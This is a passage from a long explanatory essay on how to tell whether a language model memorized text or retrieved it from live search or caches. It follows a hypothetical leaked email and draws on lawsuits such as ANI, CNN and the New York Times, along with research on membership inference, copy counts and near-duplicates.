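*ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*, a digest by the Indian intellectual property firm Intepat, notes that the output claim failed "on the evidence, not as a rule". OpenAI admitted that it had stored ANI's works at least temporarily during training, so ANI could have run a better test. It could have chosen reports from well before the cutoff and others from after it, run its prompts for both with search off, and compared the results. Matches with only the older reports would have been some evidence of memorization.

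OpenAI told the court that it had blocked ANI's website from both training and ChatGPT's search function, so ANI could no longer easily repeat its original experiment. A rerun today might produce no match even if retrieval caused the original match.

Both sides have challenged parts of the ruling. ANI appealed, and a two-judge bench declined to restrain OpenAI before hearing its side, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi HC declines to immediately restrain OpenAI from scraping ANI content*. OpenAI filed its own challenge on 21 November 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI* (2026). It argues that Indian copyright law does not apply to training on servers abroad. Mint's *Can Indian publishers sue OpenAI over ChatGPT training?* gives the hearing date as 5 December, the date already set for ANI's appeal. As reported, neither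 challenge concerns where ChatGPT got the wording.

### CNN v. Perplexity

ANI alleged memorization, but its evidence pointed to retrieval. CNN's case against Perplexity, filed in New York on 28 May 2026, alleges retrieval. CNN claims that Perplexity copied more than 17,000 CNN works, first when it collected them for its index and for live answers, and again when it reproduced them in its output to users. Neither claim requires CNN to show that a model memorized any article.

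One example involves Comet, Perplexity's web browser, which has a built-in AI assistant. PPC Land reports that CNN's screenshots show the assistant reproducing text from a paywalled CNN article beside the page asking the reader to subscribe. CNN published the article on 9 February 2026, less than four months before it sued.

The date makes memorization unlikely, but this is less certain than in ANI's case because Perplexity uses models from several companies. In February 2025, Perplexity announced Sonar, one of its own models, which was then a further-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.3. If Comet was using that version, the model was a year older than the article.

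A licence can't explain the text either. CNN and Perplexity signed preliminary terms that would have given some Comet users access to CNN's paywalled articles, but they ended the arrangement in November 2025. CNN says it blocked Perplexity's crawler before and after those negotiations.

If memorization is ruled out, the assistant might have read the text from the page in the user's browser, taken it from Perplexity's index, or found a copy on another site. Screenshots can't show which of these happened, and CNN's claim that Perplexity collected its content directly or through third parties covers more than one of them. Perplexity's records of what the assistant read would be much better evidence.

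CNN's account is an allegation that no court has tested. Perplexity replied publicly that "You can't copyright facts", as quoted in Knobbe Martens' *How CNN's Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against Perplexity AI Could Alter the Fair*. This defence concerns what the law protects and doesn't include another explanation of where the text came from. Similar suits are already under way. Bloomberg Government's *CNN Files Latest News Copyright Suit Against Perplexity AI* notes that The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune made similar claims six months earlier.

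### Caches, software bugs and stolen accounts

Some leaks that look like memorization come from a search engine's index rather than from the model's weights or the live page. In August 2024, researchers at the security company Lasso saw a LinkedIn post claiming that OpenAI was training on private code repositories from GitHub and exposing their contents. They found that the repository in question had once been public, and that Microsoft's search engine Bing had indexed it then.

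Lasso then found that Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that uses Bing, could return material from one of Lasso's own repositories, which the company had briefly made public by mistake. Its GitHub page now returned an error, but Bing had kept a copy. In February 2025, Lasso reported finding more than 20,000 repositories in the same position, affecting more than 16,000 organizations. Microsoft had by then removed public links to Bing's cached pages, but Lasso said Copilot could still reach the data.

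An owner who checked GitHub's current pages would have found nothing, and a request answered from Bing's cached copy would have left no new entry in GitHub's logs. That copy is enough to explain what Copilot returned, but it doesn't rule out memorization, since a repository that was once public could also have entered a training set. Only rerunning the prompts with search and its caches disconnected would distinguish the two explanations.

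Sometimes the model did not produce the text. On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT users began to see the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat histories, and OpenAI took the service offline. OpenAI traced the fault to an open-source library that ChatGPT used to fetch user data from a cache. When the system cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the response could stay in a shared connection and go to the next person who used that connection.

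OpenAI said that the first message of a new conversation might also have been visible if both users were active at about the same time. It said the bug might also have exposed some payment details of 1.2% of paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. No prompt could reproduce a leak like this, so the evidence for it is the timing and the text's appearance in the history list rather than in an answer.

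In January 2024, Ars Technica published screenshots from a reader who had found strangers' conversations in his ChatGPT history, including usernames and passwords that seemed to belong to a pharmacy's support system. The first report described this as ChatGPT leaking private conversations. After investigating, OpenAI said that someone had stolen the reader's login and used his account from Sri Lanka, so the conversations had taken place there.

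The reader doubted OpenAI's explanation because he had a strong password. The explanation is consistent with whole conversations appearing in his history, but outsiders could not verify the logins OpenAI reported. ChatGPT did not then let users see where their accounts had been used.

### Records to keep

Most of these checks depend on records that somebody has to save at the time. No single party in Ruth's case would hold them all:

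| Who holds it | Record | What it helps to establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agency | The full context, including stored notes and files, and the unedited answer | Whether the passage was in front of the model |
| The agency or its supplier | Search queries, page addresses, the text returned, and the times | Whether retrieval supplied the passage |
| The supplier | The exact model version, its settings, and the tools that were on | Which cutoff applies and how to repeat the request |
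| The supplier | Login times and locations, and reports of faults | Whether a stolen account or a bug put the text on the screen |
| The forum | Server logs, and the dates when the post went up, changed or came down | Whether anyone fetched the post, and when it became available |
| Ruth | The original email with its headers, and dated captures of any copies online | How old the wording is and where it had spread |

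The text that a search returned is probably the most important record to keep and among the easiest to lose. Saving only the address is not enough, because the page can change the next day. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, can later prove that a saved page is the one the chatbot received, but the page can't be recovered from the hash if nobody saved it.

The developer's training data matters too, because any later search for Ruth's email depends on it. ANI had asked the Delhi court to order OpenAI to delete ANI's works, and OpenAI replied that American law required it to preserve its training data.

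Companies often delete conversation logs on a schedule, and publishers suing OpenAI in New York have fought over deleted ChatGPT logs. So as soon as Ruth sees the draft, she should ask the agency and its supplier in writing to suspend deletion, and give them the date and time of the request. It makes more sense to preserve only the disputed session and its related searches, and to restrict who can read them, because keeping every conversation indefinitely would create a new store of private correspondence.

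## Text that appears on many websites

Suppose Ruth's passage still appears in new drafts after the investigator has searched the whole context and disconnected every live source. It probably comes from the model's weights. The tenant had posted her email on a housing forum. Say a tenants' advice site then quoted the post in full, and a dozen other sites copied the advice page. These copies make memorization more likely, because models memorize repeated text far more often than text that occurs once. They also make it harder to tell which page the model learned the passage from, and whether the email in Ruth's mailbox contributed.

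### How much repetition matters

Lemley and Cooper cite estimates that language models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences in their training data. Repetition strongly affects which sequences they memorize. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) counted how often each 100-character string occurred in the training data of several small models, then checked which strings the models generated without a prompt. On average, the models generated a string that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once.

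The obvious weakness of a correlation like this is that people repeat formulaic text, some of which a model could predict without having memorized it. The same study provides better evidence by comparing a model trained on C4, a public collection of web pages, with one trained on C4 after researchers had removed long exact repeats. The second model produced about 20 times less of its training text, so repetition seems to cause much of the reproduction.

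Developers usually remove duplicate pages before training, but this leaves many repeated passages. C4 still contained millions of strings that occurred ten or more times after that kind of cleaning, because different pages quote the same paragraph. If the advice site put its own introduction above Ruth's email, a filter that removes only identical pages would keep both the advice page and the forum thread.

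*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, a 2026 workshop paper, also calls repetition "one of the clearest predictors of memorization." But a model can fail to memorize a passage that occurs dozens of times. *Beyond Frequency* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorted passages by whether the open model Pythia 12B had memorized them. Among those it had not memorized, the average overlap between the model's continuation and the real one fell to zero for passages with 60 repetitions. Because the passages were sorted by outcome, this result can't be used to measure the effect of repetition.

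The prompt also affects how much training text a model reproduces. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) prompted three open models with ordinary sentences that did not occur in the training data. At most 0.03% of the outputs consisted entirely of training text of 50 tokens or more, compared with 0.14% to 0.52% when the prompt was the opening of a training document. With no prompt, the models often reproduced as much training text as they did from those openings, and most of it was duplicated licences, code and templates. The agency's employee typed an ordinary request, so if the model did produce Ruth's email from memory, many copies in the training data of the email, or of the template she had adapted, would help explain why.

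### Copy counts in two public corpora

Investigators rarely know how many copies of a text a model trained on, because most developers keep their training data private. Nik Khah's preprint *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (September 2026) used OLMo-2 and Pythia, two model families whose training data is public. Pythia trained on a collection called the Pile. A public index called infini-gram returns the exact number of times any string occurs in either model family's training data.

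The study looks for traces of those copies in a model's loss, which measures how improbable the model finds a text. For a sentence of n tokens:

loss = −(1/n) × [log P(y₁) + log P(y₂ | y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

Training lowers a model's loss on its training text, so an unusually low loss on a sentence might mean that the sentence was in the training data, or that it is easy to predict.

Nik Khah dealt with this by running each sentence through an OLMo-2 model and a Pythia model and subtracting the two losses. Whatever makes a sentence easy or hard should affect both models and mostly cancel. The 747 sentences were 10 to 16 words long and came from the middles of six old novels. The number of times a sentence appeared in one model's training data was largely unrelated to the number in the other's. A sentence from *Moby Dick* appeared about 100 times in OLMo-2's data and about 10 times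 in the Pile, which Pythia was trained on, while one from the Sherlock Holmes stories appeared 5 times in OLMo-2's data and 14 times in the Pile. If more copies lower a model's loss, the difference should favor OLMo-2 on the first sentence and Pythia on the second.

Comparing the two models' losses might not remove the effect of an author's style, because OLMo-2 could be better than Pythia at Melville's prose in general. Nik Khah therefore compared each sentence only with others from the same book. For models of about 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the difference in copy count and the difference in loss was −0.084. A value of −1 would mean that the loss difference always fell as the count difference rose, and 0 would mean no relation. The correlation was in the expected direction, but copy count explained less than 1% of the variation in the loss difference.

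Shuffling the data within each book produced a correlation that strong only 1.6% of the time. For a larger pair of models, with 12 and 13 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.065, which could easily be noise because shuffling matched it 6.7% of the time.

Comparing whole books would have made the evidence for memorization look overwhelming, with a correlation of −0.94 for the smaller pair. But that correlation rests on one point for each of six novels, and it weakened to −0.49 in the larger models, which should memorize more. Nik Khah suspects that the two families differ in how well they predict certain authors, though six books are too few to tell.

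### What the detection scores mean

The study also tried the simplest membership test, which labels a sentence a member if its loss is low. It scored the test by AUC (area under the curve), which here is the fraction of all pairs of one member and one non-member in which the member has the lower loss. Random guessing gets 0.5, and a perfect test gets 1.

A small OLMo-2 model scored 0.60 on ordinary sentences from the novels. The score did not rise with the number of copies, at least up to a thousand. It was 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 for those with 10 to 99, and 0.57 for those with 100 to 999, and these differences are within the margin of error.

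The score was 0.83 on famous lines, such as the openings of well-known novels and a line from the Gettysburg Address. These lines had a median of 1,192 copies in OLMo-2's data. The test compared only twelve of them with ten non-members, and the famous line had the lower loss in about 100 of the 120 pairs. With a sample this small, the 95% interval runs from 0.65 to 0.98, so the true score could be mediocre or nearly perfect.

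An AUC is also little help in judging how far to trust a single flag. Kandpal and colleagues set a threshold that flagged one in 1,000 non-training strings as training text. At that threshold, their best method detected up to 60% of heavily repeated strings and 10% of strings that occurred once. They also found that about one in 1,000 of the strings their model generated came from the training data. If a million generated strings included 1,000 copies of text that occurred only once, the test would correctly flag 100 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 other strings, so roughly ten out of eleven flags would be wrong.

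### Fame and exposure

Nik Khah describes the results as a pincer. The same-sentence comparison works only when one corpus has many more copies of a sentence than the other, relative to the other sentences. Ordinary sentences often meet this condition, but exposure to them leaves a very faint trace. The trace becomes strong above roughly a thousand copies, and a literary sentence with that many copies is almost always famous. Famous sentences are common in every large collection of web text, so the two corpora don't differ enough for the comparison. All twelve famous lines were more common in OLMo-2's data than in the Pile, by broadly similar factors.

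People parody, paraphrase, and partially quote famous lines, as well as copying them exactly. A model could learn much of a line's wording from these variants, and its low loss on the line would then be poor evidence that it trained on any particular page containing the whole line.

The pincer may not hold for larger models. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the advantage of an original sentence over an edited version grew with the number of copies, but in two smaller models it did not. All three processed the same famous lines, so fame alone can't explain why only the largest showed the pattern. Nik Khah calls this "the first crack in our own pincer". The result comes from one model, run at reduced numerical precision, and depends on the same twelve lines.

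Researchers who train their own models can avoid the problem by controlling how often each text occurs. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a 2026 study, used six levels of repetition during fine-tuning. *Hubble* (2025) describes models trained on data with passages inserted at different frequencies. A simple loss test reached a perfect AUC on the heavily repeated passages. Those passages were chosen at random, so fame can't explain the result. Repetition alone can therefore make training text clearly detectable, but nobody can run this experiment on the agency's chatbot now that it has been trained.

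Nik Khah's sentences were also no longer than 16 words, and the test measured the model's loss on them without having the model generate them. A verbatim match of 60 words is much stronger evidence than a low loss on one sentence. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust membership claims based only on loss, but much weaker reason to doubt a long match.

### Why exact counts are too low

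An exact search misses copies of a passage that differ only in where a line breaks or in whether the quotation marks are curly or straight. Infini-gram typically found no copies of a 140-word paragraph from the novels, even though both corpora contain many copies of the books. Its index for OLMo-2 also omits the data from a final stage of training. A reported count of 5 could therefore mean 5 copies or 50, even excluding near-duplicates with different wording. Errors in the counts also tend to weaken a correlation, so the real relation may be somewhat stronger than −0.08.

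If Ruth's investigator gets access to a searchable corpus, searching for several distinctive runs of 10 to 16 words would be better than searching for the whole email. A result of zero also needs checking, because a failed query can look the same as a sentence missing from the corpus. Nik Khah began each batch of searches with the opening of *Pride and Prejudice* and rejected the batch if that search had no matches.

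### Comparisons that create false evidence

A membership test needs non-members, which researchers often make by changing one word of a member. The edited sentence has the same author, subject and length, so it seems like a good control. Nik Khah made 92 such pairs by replacing a word with a near-synonym and checking that the new sentence had no exact match in OLMo-2's data. The original had the lower loss in at least 92% of the pairs, by about 0.4 per token. For a 15-token sentence, that difference makes the original about 400 times as probable as the edit.

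In the two smaller models, this gap was about the same whether the original had occurred once or a hundred times. In the largest model, it rose somewhat with more occurrences, but within the margin of error. The gap therefore mostly measured how well the author had chosen the word. For example, Jane Austen wrote "quite a week", and the edited "rather a week" is stranger whether or not a model has trained on the novel. A test that compared each original with its own edit would score above 0.9 on these data, and someone could easily publish it as a strong membership detector.

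Ruth's side could make the same mistake. An expert might change "spare key" to "extra key", find that the chatbot's model assigns a much higher probability to Ruth's wording, and present this as proof that it trained on her email. But most people write "spare key", so the model could assign that wording a higher probability without having trained on her email.

Controls from a different kind of text cause a similar problem. When Nik Khah compared the famous lines with newly written modern sentences instead of one-word edits, the AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.94, though the famous lines were the same. With only twelve lines, the rise could be partly chance. But a model trained on a lot of literature may also predict old literary English better than plain modern prose, whether or not a particular sentence was in its training data. Sensible controls for Ruth's email would be other letting agents'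 recent emails about repairs.

### OpenAI's argument about third-party sites

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023. Its complaint included examples in which ChatGPT was given the start of an article and continued it with only a few scattered differences. Cooper and Grimmelmann describe these continuations as hundreds of words long. OpenAI (2024) replied in a blog post on 8 January that the examples appeared to come from years-old articles that had "proliferated on multiple third-party websites". OpenAI also suggested that the Times had put long excerpts in its prompts and picked its examples from many attempts.

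If other sites had copies of an article before training ended, a match can't show that the model learned the article from nytimes.com. That weakens claim 4, which is about the particular source. Showing that the Times's own pages played no part would require much more evidence, namely that the copies contained the reproduced passages and were in the training data, and that the model learned the passages without the Times's pages. OpenAI linked to some of the sites but did not publish how many copies its training data contained.

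The argument is no reason to doubt that the model memorized the articles. Copies of a news report on other websites make it predictable to a model only if the model trains on them, and learning the text from those copies is memorization. OpenAI's post supports this by explaining that memorization is more common when pieces of a text "appear on lots of different public websites". If OpenAI is right about the copies, they help explain why ChatGPT reproduced these articles and not others.

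Objections to the prompts only slightly weaken the evidence that the model memorized the text. If a prompt contains a long excerpt, only the words the model produces after it should count. Picking examples from many attempts makes reproduction look more common than it is, but luck doesn't produce hundreds of matching words.

The Times's lawyer, Ian Crosby, replied that the post "concedes that OpenAI used The Times's work" (Metz, 2024, *OpenAI accuses New York Times of ‘not telling the full story’*). The post does call the Times one of many data sources, which supports his claim about use in general, but it doesn't identify the pages from which OpenAI took any particular article.

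### Testing the argument on news articles

Freeman, Rippe and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs*, tested OpenAI's models and several others on three groups of Times articles. They used 99 articles from the complaint, 100 others published by December 2022, which were probably in the training data, and 90 published after training had ended. For each article they measured the longest unbroken run of characters that it shared with the model's output. In the test closest to the Times's method, the averages for GPT-4 were:

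| Articles | Average longest match, in characters | Answers excluded because of refusals or filters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the complaint | 69.5 | 69% |
| Other older articles | 30.9 | 4% |
| Published after training | 26.9 | 0% |

GPT-4 can't have memorized the newest articles, so the 27 characters that matched in them, or about five words, are roughly what to expect without memorization. Matches in the other older articles were barely longer. GPT-4 had probably trained on many of those articles, but on average this test found almost no sign of that training.

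Matches with the complaint articles averaged about a dozen words, far shorter than those the Times had shown. Freeman and colleagues couldn't reproduce the longest matches, perhaps because OpenAI had changed its models since the lawsuit. The average is also probably too low, because a filter that blocks long matches removes the strongest cases. Across the models they tested, matches with the complaint articles grew with model size while matches with the new articles did not, which is consistent with memorization.

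They concluded that models are much more likely to memorize frequently republished articles. That fits the other research, but they didn't count the copies, so their data don't establish it. The Times had also picked its examples because ChatGPT reproduced them, so models were likely to reproduce more of those articles than of an arbitrary sample, whatever the cause.

A fairer test would choose articles by copy count before prompting a model at all. It might take 100 widely copied reports and 100 of the same age and kind that have only ever appeared on the Times's site. If the model reproduced long passages from the second group too, third-party copies could not explain them. (Other methods for separating copies need access to the training data or the ability to train new models.)

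### DNyuz

Word-for-word copies of New York Times articles exist on other websites, such as DNyuz, a site run from Armenia. BuzzFeed News exposed DNyuz in 2020 for copying articles from several publishers and selling advertising on them. Harrison Dupré's *Amid New York Times Lawsuit, ChatGPT Is Citing Plagiarized Versions* reported in the summer of 2024 that ChatGPT was citing the site. When asked how carmakers sell data about people's driving, ChatGPT based its answer on DNyuz's copy of a Times investigation and did not mention the Times.

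This was retrieval, so it doesn't show that any model trained on DNyuz. But the site was already copying articles in 2020, and its pages could have entered a training corpus like any others.

The Times had barred OpenAI's crawlers from its site, but ChatGPT still used the text of its articles. A publisher's block therefore doesn't prove that a developer lacked the publisher's text, and it doesn't rule out memorization. A Times spokesperson told Harrison Dupré that using a site that copied articles was "an apparent effort to engage in data laundering". That remark doesn't establish OpenAI's intent, since a search tool could pick up DNyuz simply because it ranked well.

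### Books and their quotations

Fiction gives a broader view of how closely a model's knowledge follows what is on the web. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) took 100 short passages from each of 571 novels and other works of fiction. Each passage contained one character's name and no other names. They hid the name and asked GPT-4 to fill it in. One of the researchers got none right on the same task, and always answering "Mary" would have been correct 0.6% of the time. GPT-4 scored 98% on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% on the first *Harry Potter* book, but averaged about 2% on a group of English-language novels from outside Britain and the United States.

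They then searched for ten-word strings from each book on Google and Bing and in two public training corpora, C4 and the Pile. The rank correlation between GPT-4's score and the number of hits was between 0.70 and 0.84 for books published before 1928, and between 0.21 and 0.41 for later books, which is still far too strong to be chance. Google returned an average of 3,074 results for the strings from *Harry Potter* and 41 for those from *A Game of Thrones*.

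Chang and colleagues suggest that a book's popularity explains both its web copies and its memorization, because a popular book also turns up in more book collections and academic articles. They don't claim that the web copies caused the memorization. The correlation would look much the same whether a developer had trained on a pirated file of the whole novel, on thousands of quotations, or on both.

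Quotations posted online could cover a surprising amount of a book. After sites with full texts, the most common sources of in-copyright passages included Goodreads, where readers post quotations, and study sites such as Course Hero and Quizlet. The passages were a random sample, so they were not just famous lines. A model's strong performance on a novel is therefore weak evidence that its developer had a copy of the complete book.

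A model might also answer correctly without having memorized the text verbatim. If it had trained only on plot summaries, it might still recognize a scene and supply the right name. When GPT-4 guessed wrong, it tended to give names from books it had learned well, so some of its correct answers for those books may have been lucky guesses.

One result in the study does have direct support from training data. BERT, an older model, scored close to zero on nearly every book but 13% on *Fifty Shades of Grey*. A main source of its training data was BookCorpus, which its creators had described as free books by unpublished authors. The researchers found the novel in it. E. L. James had first published the story on a fan fiction site, so even here it isn't obvious how the text reached the collection.

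### The BIG-bench marker

BIG-bench is a large set of tests for language models, released in 2022. Its creators put a unique string of random characters in the test files and asked developers to leave any document containing it out of their training data. A model trained on the tests might already know the answers and score too high. Several models can nonetheless recite the string, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, according to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*.

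Nobody can predict a random string like the BIG-bench marker, so a model that recites it with search disconnected and no copy in the prompt must have memorized it. The recitation is therefore unusually clear evidence for the first three claims. But these models could have learned the marker without training on the BIG-bench tests, because it appears in many other places. Other test makers included it in their own markers so that existing filters would catch their files too, and people quote it in blog posts about AI evaluation.

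*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that Google removes documents that contain the test questions rather than filtering by marker. A blog post that quotes the marker but none of the questions would pass that filter, so Gemini could recite the marker even if Google had removed every BIG-bench question.

An investigator who wanted to show that a model trained on the tests would ask it for parts that people seldom quote. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (jmason.ie, 2024) reports one such check, in which GPT-4-base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual chat training, perfectly recalled large portions of code from several of the 19 tasks tested. OpenAI had already disclosed in its 2023 report that BIG-bench material got into GPT-4's training data, as *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) notes. Even the recalled code could have come from someone else's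 copy of the files. That hardly matters for a benchmark, because the scores are unreliable either way, but it matters a great deal to Ruth, whose complaint is about her mailbox. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, another 2026 paper, warns that a test may easily detect some version of a text in the training data while finding no sign of the exact record in dispute.

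## Near-duplicates, fragments and paraphrases

Suppose the developer lets Ruth's investigator search the training data, and a search for her email finds nothing. If the search looked only for text identical to hers, the model might still have learned the passage from copies with small differences, such as another agent's version of the template. How strongly a negative result counts against memorization depends on which differences the search tolerates and on how much a model learns from nearly identical text.

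### How n-gram matching works

Most searches of large corpora look for shared n-grams, because comparing whole passages takes far more computation. The program lists every run of n consecutive tokens in a passage and checks whether any of them occurs in the corpus. Under the definition that Liu and colleagues use, a single shared run makes the passage a member. Take a sentence that Ruth might have written:

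> The engineer will call on Thursday morning, so please leave the spare key with your neighbour.

The sentence has 17 tokens, counting each word and the comma as one token and ignoring the full stop. It contains eight 10-token runs, starting at tokens 1 to 8, and all of them include the comma, which is token 8. If the copy in the training data lacks the comma, a search with n = 10 therefore finds no match. A search with n = 9 does find one, because the nine words after the comma are intact. But if the copy also has the American spelling "neighbor", the longest shared run falls to eight words, and a search with n = 9 fails too.

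A smaller n catches such copies but also matches unrelated text. With n = 5, the words "please leave the spare key" would link Ruth's email to every message that contains them. Meta set n to 8 tokens when it checked Llama 3's training data for test questions, while developers who remove duplicates commonly set it to 50. The altered sentence would match Ruth's at 8 tokens but is too short to match anything at 50.

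A search can also miss a match because of capitalization. Models split "Thursday" and "THURSDAY" into different tokens, so a passage in capitals may share very few tokens with the same passage in ordinary type.

### Deleting text and retraining

Liu and colleagues deleted every exact occurrence of selected passages from the training data and trained new models on the rest. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted passages, which shows how often a model can complete text that an exact search would not find. The models were of the GPT-2 type, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and the full training data was 33.6 billion tokens of web pages. Each deleted passage was the first 50 tokens of a document, and the original model with 1.6 billion parameters had completed 151,598 of them word for word. The deletions removed only about 0.05% of the training data. New models of each size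 completed a similar share of the deleted passages.

To find the cause, the researchers picked a few of these openings at random and searched the original data for text within 20 edits of each. They found near-duplicates for every one, which is unsurprising given the examples they print. One comes from a genealogy site and asks where the Irish McSweeney family came from and what its coat of arms is, and another asks the same questions about the English Ragsdale family. If the McSweeney opening is deleted, the model can still learn its wording from the many pages about other surnames. The examples also include citations to study guides and a page giving the phase of the Moon on a particular date.

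The stricter filter that cut the share to about 1% deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a listed opening. More of the remaining completions were patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. Models trained on different data could also complete many of these, which suggests that they were predictable. However, five-token matches are so common that the filter removed about 31% of all training tokens. The new model therefore had much less text to learn from, which may explain part of the drop.

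The 40% figure is a share of only those passages that the first model could already complete. All of them were openings of web documents, where titles and standard wording are common, so the figure is probably lower for a paragraph in the middle of an ordinary letter. Liu and colleagues found no case of what they call creative generalization, where a model produces a distinctive passage with nothing similar in its training data. That finding helps Ruth because it makes it unlikely that the model composed 60 distinctive words of hers from scratch.

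The experiment is less encouraging if she wants the passage gone, because a model retrained without her email might still learn enough from other versions of the template to produce most of her wording.

### Training on altered copies

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested whether a model could learn a text from altered copies alone. They chose three recent texts of about 1,000 characters each: part of a New York Times article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and part of a Google announcement about a quantum chip. For each text, they produced 2,000 altered versions designed to share no n-gram of a chosen length with the original, then fine-tuned open models on them. They counted a completion as a success if it was more than 90% similar to the original.

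| Alteration | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Replacing about half the tokens with random ones, in different places each time | Even the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, completed the text word for word |
| Switching letters at random between capitals and lower case | Generally worked |
| Both of these together | Worked, but small models failed more often |
| Cutting the text into overlapping chunks and padding each with random tokens | Mostly failed with 25-token chunks; some models succeeded with 100-token chunks |

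A model can learn a text from copies in which half the tokens are wrong. If each token is kept half the time, any two neighbouring tokens are both kept in a quarter of the versions, or about 500 of the 2,000. The random replacements differ each time, so only the original token keeps recurring in its position. The chunks may have failed because the model trained only on short stretches of the text surrounded by noise, never on the whole sequence.

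Success generally improved with model size, so today's largest models might need fewer or cleaner hints. However, the researchers could not produce the effect with "natural" data, and 2,000 garbled versions of an email would not appear online by accident.

The closest everyday equivalent is a popular template. Hundreds of letting agents might send the same letter with different names, dates and addresses. A model could learn the shared wording from their letters without training on Ruth's email, but it could not learn from them the details that only her email contained. If the draft included one of those details and the employee had not typed it, the other agents' letters would be a poor explanation for it.

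### Does a near-duplicate count?

The objection by Cooper and colleagues, that near-duplicates should count as members, depends on how near a copy has to be. For a distance d between passages of the same length and a tolerance ε, they count a passage s as a member of the training data D if

d(y, s) ≤ ε for at least one passage y in D

One suitable distance is edit distance, the smallest number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one passage into the other. Removing Ruth's comma and respelling "neighbour" takes two edits, so a tolerance of five would make her sentence a member. A passage is a non-member only if the data contains nothing within the tolerance, which is a much stronger condition than containing no exact copy.

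Choosing a tolerance is as awkward as choosing n. When Cooper and colleagues measured near-verbatim extraction from *The Da Vinci Code*, they accepted outputs within five edits of a 50-token passage. The McSweeney and Ragsdale openings differ by at least six words: the surname three times, the nationality twice and a copyright year. At a tolerance of five, having one opening in the training data would not make the other a member, although any reader would say they came from the same page template.

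Much of this dispute is about how to define membership. Both groups accept that the model completed the deleted openings and that the training data still held similar ones. Liu and colleagues describe some of the deleted openings as members under a different definition. In a talk on the paper, they said that a definition should match "the downstream consequences we care about", which seems right. A novelist who finds her book in a training set won't care that the punctuation is different, but Ruth does care whether the developer had her email or another agent's letter.

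Researchers also disagree about whether a completion reliably shows that the training data contained the text or something close to it. For ordinary web text, Liu's own results mostly support Cooper and colleagues. The researchers found near-duplicates for every opening they traced, and few completions passed the strict filter. Comparison with similar non-training text can control for predictable completions.

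The altered copies are an exception. When half the tokens are random, a 50-token stretch contains about 25 wrong ones. The chance that a given stretch contains five or fewer is about two in a billion, so almost certainly none of the 2,000 versions would count as near-duplicates at a tolerance of five. The models still completed the original text, which shows that they trained on information derived from it, but not that they trained on a recognizable copy. This would matter if a developer had deliberately disguised test questions in its training data, a possibility that Liu and colleagues raise, but it is a remote concern for a letting agency.

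Cooper and colleagues say that a positive result at a given tolerance shows only that the training data held the text or a near-verbatim version of it. The broader definition therefore makes it harder for Ruth to tell which version the model learned from, and the difficulty grows as more variants count as members.

### How much an altered copy contributes

An altered copy can contribute almost as much to memorization as an exact one. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured this in *The mosaic memory of large language models*. They generated new 100-token passages and inserted ten copies of each into public-domain books. In the main tests, one copy was exact and the other nine had the same kind of alteration. They then trained small open models further on these books and checked how well a membership test could distinguish the inserted passages from similar ones they had left out.

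They also ran the experiment with different numbers of exact copies. If the altered set did as well on the membership test as ν exact copies, the contribution of each altered copy is

ρ = (ν − 1) / 9

The formula subtracts one because one of the ten copies was always exact. In one run with 10 of the 100 tokens replaced, the set was worth 6.36 exact copies, so each altered copy was worth 5.36/9, or about 0.6 of an exact one. The averages for GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, were:

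| Alteration | Value of each copy, where an exact copy is 1 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 token in 100 replaced | 0.90 |
| 5 tokens replaced | 0.78 |
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.65 |
| 20 tokens replaced | 0.45 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| One random token inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.83 |
| 20-token pieces scattered separately through the data | 0.48 |
| Pieces shuffled so that 10% of token pairs change order | 0.53 |

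Three other models gave similar results for replaced tokens. With 10 tokens replaced, the values for the four models ranged from 0.60 to 0.65. Shilov and colleagues call this "mosaic memory" because the model assembles a passage from overlapping pieces of different copies.

Suppose the training data contained the forum's exact copy of Ruth's email and nine letters from other agents, each with about 8 of the 81 tokens changed. If each letter counts as 0.6 of an exact copy, the nine would add the equivalent of 5.4 copies, for a total of 6.4. An exact search would find only one, so its count is a lower bound on the model's exposure to the wording.

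These values measure how easily a test detects a passage, not how readily a model produces it. Shilov and colleagues also gave a larger model, GPT-Neo 2.7B, the first 50 tokens of each passage and compared its continuation with the real one. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.11 after training on one exact copy. It rose to 0.20 when they added nine copies with 10 tokens replaced, and to 0.34 with ten exact copies. The altered copies made reproduction more likely, but the model's continuations were still far from identical to the original.

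The difference between detection and production may also explain why scattered pieces score 0.48 here, while most of Liu's models failed to learn from 25-token chunks. Each piece of a passage can be detectable even if the model can't put the pieces together. The one exact copy may also have raised the score, and because it was always present, the mosaic experiments can't isolate the effect of altered copies. Liu's retraining experiment is better evidence of that effect because it removed every exact copy of the tested openings.

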